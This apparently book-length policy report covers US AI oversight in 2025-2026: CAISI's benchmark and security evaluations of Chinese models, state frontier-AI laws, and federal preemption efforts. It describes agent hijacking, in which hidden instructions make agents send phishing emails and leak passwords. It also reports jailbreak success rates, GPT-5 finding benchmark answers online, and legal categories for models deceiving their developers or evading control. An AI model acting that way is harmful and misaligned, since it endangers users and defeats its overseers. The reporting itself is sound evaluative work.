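| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
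|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA | Postgraduate science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
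| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek's best model scored at least 30 points below the best American score on the hacking benchmarks, but was almost level on knowledge questions. CAISI's summary that DeepSeek "lags" is accurate in comparison with the best American models. However, DeepSeek V3.1 did better than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on every benchmark in this table except the two for hacking. That comparison was more relevant to someone choosing a model to download, but the headline findings did not mention it.

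NIST reported that CAISI, reviewing its test transcripts, found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise in the Cybench benchmark by finding the answer online. Cybench has 40 exercises, so three of them would account for at most 7.5 points of the 33.5-point gap between GPT-5 and V3.1.

CAISI's security tests produced the largest differences. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The published summary gives the ratio but not how often any of the models failed.

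The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model complies despite being trained to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. This matters most to a company that builds a product on the model and needs the safeguards to hold when customers use it, because a determined attacker who has the weights can remove them anyway.

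The result on cost attracted attention because DeepSeek was known for being cheap. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) reports that the American model GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model, but the comparison is reasonable if both do the work equally well, because customers pay for the result. Prices change quickly, however, and the finding did not last. In May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 more cost-efficient than the most competitive American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks, although it judged V4's capabilities to be about eight months behind those of the American leaders, according to NIST.

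CAISI also tested for political content. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later evaluation, Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent when asked in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek evaluation and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

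Both evaluations also measured adoption. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Kimi had a tenth of R1's downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face a month after release.

Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But MeriTalk quoted CAISI's warnings that the results were preliminary, that the measurements had known methodological limitations, and that including a model did not imply it was better than any other.

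Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with few restrictions and so has an interest in the subject, wrote the most detailed attack. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a political hit piece. He objected that outsiders could not check the private benchmarks, that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that it had left out other open models such as Meta's Llama. He also pointed out that CAISI had presented no evidence of backdoors or spying, and that a model running on a user's own computer sends nothing to China.

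Private benchmarks do prevent outsiders from repeating a test, although they also stop developers from training their models on the answers. Testing additional open models would have shown whether DeepSeek's weak safeguards were common among them. But Hartford overstated the problem when he wrote that CAISI made no comparison with other open models, because it included gpt-oss, which is one. His point about data staying on the user's computer also doesn't address the hijacking test, since a hijacked agent can send out passwords wherever its model runs.

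The tests seem to have been competent, and the finding in favour of V4 suggests that CAISI's staff could publish results the administration would not welcome. CAISI's choice of which models to test is more revealing. In late 2024 AISI and its British counterpart published results of their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, whereas the two developers whose models CAISI publicly evaluated in 2025 were both Chinese.

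### The consortium, the taskforce and the international network

AISI had also organised three groups of partners, of which the interagency one did best. This was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which AISI set up on 20 November 2024, after the election, to pool expertise for testing models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, who came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, with ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. A weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear materials is dangerous, which NIST's staff mostly can't, and secrecy around the subject makes it hard to hire outsiders to do so.

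AISI had created the taskforce to carry out Biden's national security memorandum, and CAISI took it over and expanded it to more than 10 agencies by May 2026. The memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, but agencies can choose to cooperate without one.

The industry consortium had brought together more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations to develop guidelines for measuring AI. After the new agreement of March 2025, it seems to have done little for a long period. When NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026, NIST said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, written in July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August.

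NIST said the revived consortium will focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote the use of American AI. FedScoop described the renaming as part of the continuing change in approach under Trump. However, the consortium's six groups include one on the risks and impacts of AI systems and another, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, on weaknesses of language models. The second group has "Bias Effects" in its title and plans to study misinformation, a word the White House had told NIST to remove from the Risk Management Framework ten months earlier. These topics seem to have survived the objection to the vocabulary because intelligence analysts need to know when a model is wrong or slanted.

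The amended agreement now gives members a fixed paragraph to use about the consortium, forbids any further public statements, and requires them to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. An agency has good reason to stop companies from advertising its endorsement, but a university that wants to criticise the consortium's work will find these terms uncomfortable.

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The group has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, also dropping the word "safety." According to NIST, it has continued its technical work under the new name, including a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI, and CAISI has worked jointly with the British institute. This cooperation fits awkwardly with CAISI's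 task of resisting foreign regulation, since some governments in the network want test methods so that they can regulate, though the technical staff seem to have managed both so far.

### Whether the purpose changed

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the renaming. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. The group had reason to emphasise continuity, because it wanted Congress and the companies to keep supporting the office. But there is good evidence for its view: Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems, though with more attention to their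 commercial potential.

CAISI continued to test American models, and the change of name made no visible difference to this work. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The 2024 agreements were meant to make this sort of testing possible.

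Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School took the opposite view in July, arguing that the change marked a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to a policy that put innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". He based this on the language of the announcement and read too much into it in one respect, since an office that put speed above everything would be unlikely to keep looking for flaws in a leading American company's products. But he was right that the purpose had changed. AISI existed to find out whether advanced AI was dangerous and to help reduce the danger. CAISI has that job for a shorter list of dangers, and it must also show that American AI is better than Chinese AI and defend American companies against foreign rules.

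These jobs can conflict. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing it would help users and foreign regulators but hurt a company that the centre is supposed to promote. AISI depended on companies' goodwill and might also have hesitated to publish, but it had no instruction to help them compete. A statute could have protected the testing from this pressure by giving CAISI a fixed mission and a duty to publish. In 2025 only Lutnick's press statement and the Action Plan defined the centre's mission. The administration could replace both as easily as it had issued them, and it renamed the centre again in autumn 2026.

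## State laws on frontier developers, 2025 to 2026

After Trump revoked Biden's EO 14110, no federal rule required an AI developer to tell anyone about its safety tests. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two start a year later. The three laws, which a governor cannot revoke by signature, revived part of Biden's order and turned some of the companies' voluntary pledges of July 2023 into legal duties.

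### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and convened a working group to advise on regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower and focused on disclosure. The state Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final text on 29 September 2025.

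The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as EO 14110. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial retraining. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

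The law is aimed at catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
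- evaded the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

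SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could comply with a weak plan. But once a company publishes its plan, the state can fine the company for violating it, which was not true of the White House commitments. The Legislature found that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and gave as its reason for legislating that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

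Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models.

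Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the damage is on the scale described above.

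The fourth type of incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's network and stole data, but hurt nobody, might therefore not be reportable unless it had also deceived its developer in this way.

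SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their report. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

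Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The bill the legislature had passed was tougher than SB 53 in some ways. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

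Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed changes with the legislature when she signed it. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law into line with California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

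The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The required frameworks and transparency reports are also nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls them identical, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California asks only how it "approaches" them. A vague framework would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

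New York's deadline for incident reports is also much shorter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so the law could become stricter without another vote in the legislature. The Attorney General enforces the main duties in court.

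New York also has a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The requirement takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Some accounts say registration starts in November 2026, but the amended text contains no such date.

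The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so an employee in New York who wants to report a dangerous model would need protection from another law.

### Illinois's SB 315 and the market for auditors

The Illinois bill passed with strong support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

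The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's registration requirement, fines and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Companies must report to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

The main addition is a yearly audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the law's framework and disclosure provisions, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety and access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial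 interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit will make it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe, so a company with low standards could pass by meeting them. The company also chooses and pays its auditor and can look for a more lenient one the following year, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

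Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement, but California had considered one earlier. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a yearly audit from 2026, according to a summary on LegiPlex. It would also have made the developer keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years. Illinois's law has almost the same retention rule.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The criteria will cover the organizations' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Hiring one of these organizations is voluntary. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited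 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

The other bill, AB 1405, requires the agency to establish a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. CIO Dive reported that the bill also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. California will have one, but doesn't require developers to use the auditors it approves. California's criteria are due on the day that Illinois's audit requirement begins, and the registry could come a year later, so the first companies to hire auditors for Illinois may have to judge the auditors' competence without much help from either state. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and saw the California bills as preparation for compulsory audits.

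SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead on assessing AI's risks "since Washington, D.C., is unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). His remark was unfair to CAISI, which was testing models, but no federal law required developers to cooperate with it.

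### What came from EO 14110 and what is new

| Subject | EO 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Notice of planned training runs | To the Commerce Department | None | None | None |
| Safety plan | None | Published | Published, in detail | Published, from 2028 |
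| Safety results for new models | Red-team results, to the Commerce Department | Published summary | Published summary | Published summary, machine-readable |
| Risks from internal use | No separate report | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | None | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
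| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | No section | Yes |
| Registration | None | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for main duties | None in the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Office that receives reports | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
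| Start | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |

The computation threshold is the clearest element of Biden's order to survive in the state laws. The order and the state laws also cover much the same dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking and escape from human control. The order defined these dangers by what a model could do, and the state laws added a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

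None of the three state laws kept the order's most useful feature for national security, which would have given the government notice of large training runs before they began. A developer can train a model for months without notifying any of the three states about that run. The states also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. Their definition of a frontier model covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised model for designing proteins or viruses falls outside all three laws, however large it is. Owners of big computing clusters have no duties under these laws unless they are also developers.

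In return, the state laws give the public documents that the order would have sent only to officials. Under the order, a company that had run no safety tests had none to report. The laws partly close this gap by requiring large developers to publish a plan for assessing their models and to follow it.

The revenue threshold is also new. The Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which addresses one of the complaints about EO 14110. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very powerful model while still earning too little to face most of the duties. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might need to pass another law.

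The computation threshold will also be harder to update than Biden's, which the Commerce Secretary could change. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the Legislature can enact them.

The drafters were more open about copying each other than about copying Biden's EO 14110. SB 53's findings credit the governor's working group and do not mention the order. Newsom's signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's amended law repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. In *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Illinois Senate Republicans said their state's bill was modelled on the California and New York laws.

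Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say they do, and that Illinois's law adds to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. For frontier developers, the second view is more convincing, because the laws use the same definitions and thresholds and differ mostly in deadlines and paperwork. Connecticut's SB 5 also concerns AI, but both firms counted only California, New York and Illinois as states with laws of this kind.

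### What one developer owes

Take a company that has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and had revenue of $700 million in 2025. It offers the model in all three states. On 4 December 2026 its duties under these laws all come from California:

- Publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it and review it every year.
- Publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model.
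- Send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- Tell its safety staff about their rights, provide an anonymous channel and not retaliate against them.
- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

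The company has no duties yet under the New York or Illinois law, but it should be preparing its disclosure statements. If its revenue for 2026 is also above $500 million, New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027. The company can reuse most of its California framework if that framework is detailed enough. It must also file the disclosure statement, pay its share of the costs, report incidents within 72 hours and agree with the New York office on a schedule for its summaries on internal use.

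In Illinois it must file a separate statement and pay a fee from the same day, when the whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline also begin. The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is less clear. The statute sets no separate date for them, so on a plain reading they are due from 1 January 2027, but a large developer's report summarises assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. A cautious company would file from 2027, which should add little work because California and New York require nearly the same report.

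From 1 January 2028, the company must have a framework that meets Illinois's law and must hire an auditor every year. By then it would probably report incidents within 72 hours everywhere, since it would be hard to justify telling California about an incident twelve days after telling New York.

The fines are small for a company of this size. A $1 million penalty is about 0.14 per cent of its annual revenue, and even $3 million is less than half a per cent. The $30 million penalty in New York's original bill would have been more than 4 per cent. Several violations could bring several fines, and the company might worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit. If its revenue fell to $400 million, it would no longer need a framework, an audit or summaries of its risk assessments, but it would still have to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

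### Compliance and enforcement so far

By early December 2026, companies could have filed reports or faced enforcement under only one of the three laws, California's. The frameworks and transparency reports are public, so outsiders can check whether a company has published them and compare its promises with its later conduct. They cannot check incident reports this way, because those are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries on internal use and whistleblower reports.

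From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised reports on incidents, and the state's Attorney General must report on whistleblowers. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029. A low number in California's first report would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong, because the law's definition of an incident excludes many accidents. Enforcement by the Attorney General would be easier to notice, because the state can collect a penalty only through the courts.

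### What a state cannot supply

The three laws give state offices documents but no access to the models, and no power to test a model or block its release because it is dangerous. The disclosure statements required in New York and Illinois come closest to licensing, but a company only has to file accurate information and pay its share. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

A state could hire its own testers, who could find many software flaws and weak safeguards. But those testers, like California's verification organisations and Illinois's auditors, would need federal clearance and cooperation to do the kind of classified testing of AI models for nuclear weapons risks that the Energy Department's laboratories can do for CAISI. States also cannot run national export controls or make treaties, and they need federal help to use secret intelligence about foreign attackers.

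The three state laws mostly do not regulate the federal government's own use of AI. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

The states did leave room for federal rules on incidents. California's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting requirements if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York has a similar provision, as does Illinois, which also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates the state law. So if the federal government published strict enough guidance on reporting incidents, California could fine a large developer that chose to follow it and then broke it, even if the guidance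 was voluntary at the federal level.

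## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

From the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress and then President Trump tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such measure. No court was known to have struck down a state AI law at the administration's request, and no state was known to have lost federal money over one. But Colorado replaced its AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it in court, and a Utah AI bill died after the White House opposed it.

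### Two attempts in Congress

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill that carried much of Trump's domestic programme, and the House passed it (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, arguing that state rules would hold back the market. More than 260 state legislators and many state attorneys general objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once it was certain to fail.

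House Republicans tried again that autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that House majority leader Steve Scalise wanted to add a ban to the annual defence bill, which members often use to carry unrelated measures. Trump backed him, writing that China would catch up unless the United States had "one Federal Standard". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called the proposal "a poison pill", and Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, said nobody could argue that it had anything to do with defence. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

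Both proposals would have stopped states from enforcing their rules and would not have replaced them with a federal rule, so they were easy to oppose, even for Republicans who disliked a particular state law.

### What EO 14365 told agencies to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He called on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told federal agencies to act against the most "onerous and excessive" state laws in the meantime. The order as issued names only one of these laws, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force AI models to produce false results.

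| Tool and agency | How it was meant to work | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force, Justice Department | Challenge state laws that burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful | 10 January 2026 | Announced on 9 January; merged into a broader task force in October |
| List of "onerous" laws, Commerce Department | Identify laws that conflict with federal policy and refer some to the task force | 11 March 2026 | No known publication |
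| Broadband funds, Commerce Department | Deny some federal broadband money to states with laws on the list | 11 March 2026 | No known loss of money by any state |
| Other grants, all agencies | Consider limiting grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce it | None | No known loss of money by any state |
| Disclosure standard, Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that displaces conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | No known proceeding |
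| Policy statement, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that require changes to truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; not final |
| Legislative recommendation, White House | Propose a national framework that displaces conflicting state laws | None | Framework published on 20 March |

The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet networks in places with poor service. Trump threatened only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building the networks, so a state on the list could keep its construction money.

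Several of these tools depended on the Commerce Department's list. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* described Commerce first identifying laws and then referring them to the Justice Department. The broadband condition also applied to states on the list, and the FCC's 90-day period began only when Commerce published it. But the Justice Department did not have to wait for the list, because the order let it choose its own targets.

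Trump also ordered that his legislative recommendation not propose preempting state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, or states' own purchase and use of AI. His advisers could add other exemptions. ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that child safety was carved out from "federal preemption efforts", but the exemptions in section 8(b) limit only the recommendation to Congress. The Justice Department could still challenge a child safety law.

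### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Federal law here includes the Constitution, treaties, statutes, and regulations that Congress has authorized agencies to issue. An executive order binds only federal agencies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president power to change the rights of a state or company. No statute lets the president cancel state AI laws, so California could still have sued developers under SB 53 even if Commerce had put that law on its list.

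Congress can override a state law by saying so in a statute. Even if the statute doesn't say so, it overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law seriously obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. An agency can also override state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has delegated to it, and Congress has not given any agency general authority over AI models. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, so it would have to explain why that authority covers a developer's safety reports.

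A court can block a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or regulation or violates the Constitution. EO 14365 suggests challenges based on interstate commerce and existing federal regulations, but LawAI noted that the order also lets the Justice Department use any other legal basis.

The commerce argument is that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork, most of which came from pigs raised in other states. California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier laws to local and outside developers alike, so those laws would be hard to challenge on this ground. Free speech may be a better argument, because the laws make companies publish documents about their models. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state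 laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment.

Funding conditions don't require preemption, since a state might decide it would rather have the money than keep a law. But Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and agencies can add conditions only where statutes allow it. Trump accepted this limit by making states ineligible for broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

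### The Utah letter and the March framework

The administration's most direct action against a frontier safety bill was a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have applied to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as in California. The bill also called for child protection plans for large chatbots.

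On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. The timing suggests that the letter contributed to the bill's failure, though bills fail for many reasons. Republican voters don't seem to have held the dispute against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

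On 20 March the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for the minimally burdensome national standard that Trump had promised. The framework could not override state laws until Congress enacted it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

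### Colorado and the other lawsuits

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 as SB 24-205, was the first state AI law the administration tried to defeat in court. The act applied to AI systems that help make decisions on matters such as mortgages, student admissions and job applications, and was not a frontier safety law. It required developers and users of these systems to prevent discrimination and make certain disclosures.

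xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. Its claims included that the Act was too vague and burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

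The department's announcement did not claim that federal AI policy overrode the Act. The equal protection argument would also be of little use against the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which address catastrophic risks and do not require comparing races or sexes.

No court decided whether either set of claims was right. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace or amend the Act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then protected companies from investigation and penalties for violations up to 14 days after the court decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which would block the Act during the lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported the order.

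Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on the legislature, but Colorado had already postponed the Act in August 2025, months before EO 14365, and many local businesses had wanted changes since 2024. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but it did not get a court decision it could use against other states.

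In a separate case, xAI sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. Of the known cases, this one has come closest to a ruling on a law like SB 53, since both laws compel developers to disclose information.

In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give a court its views without joining the case. There is no known federal lawsuit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

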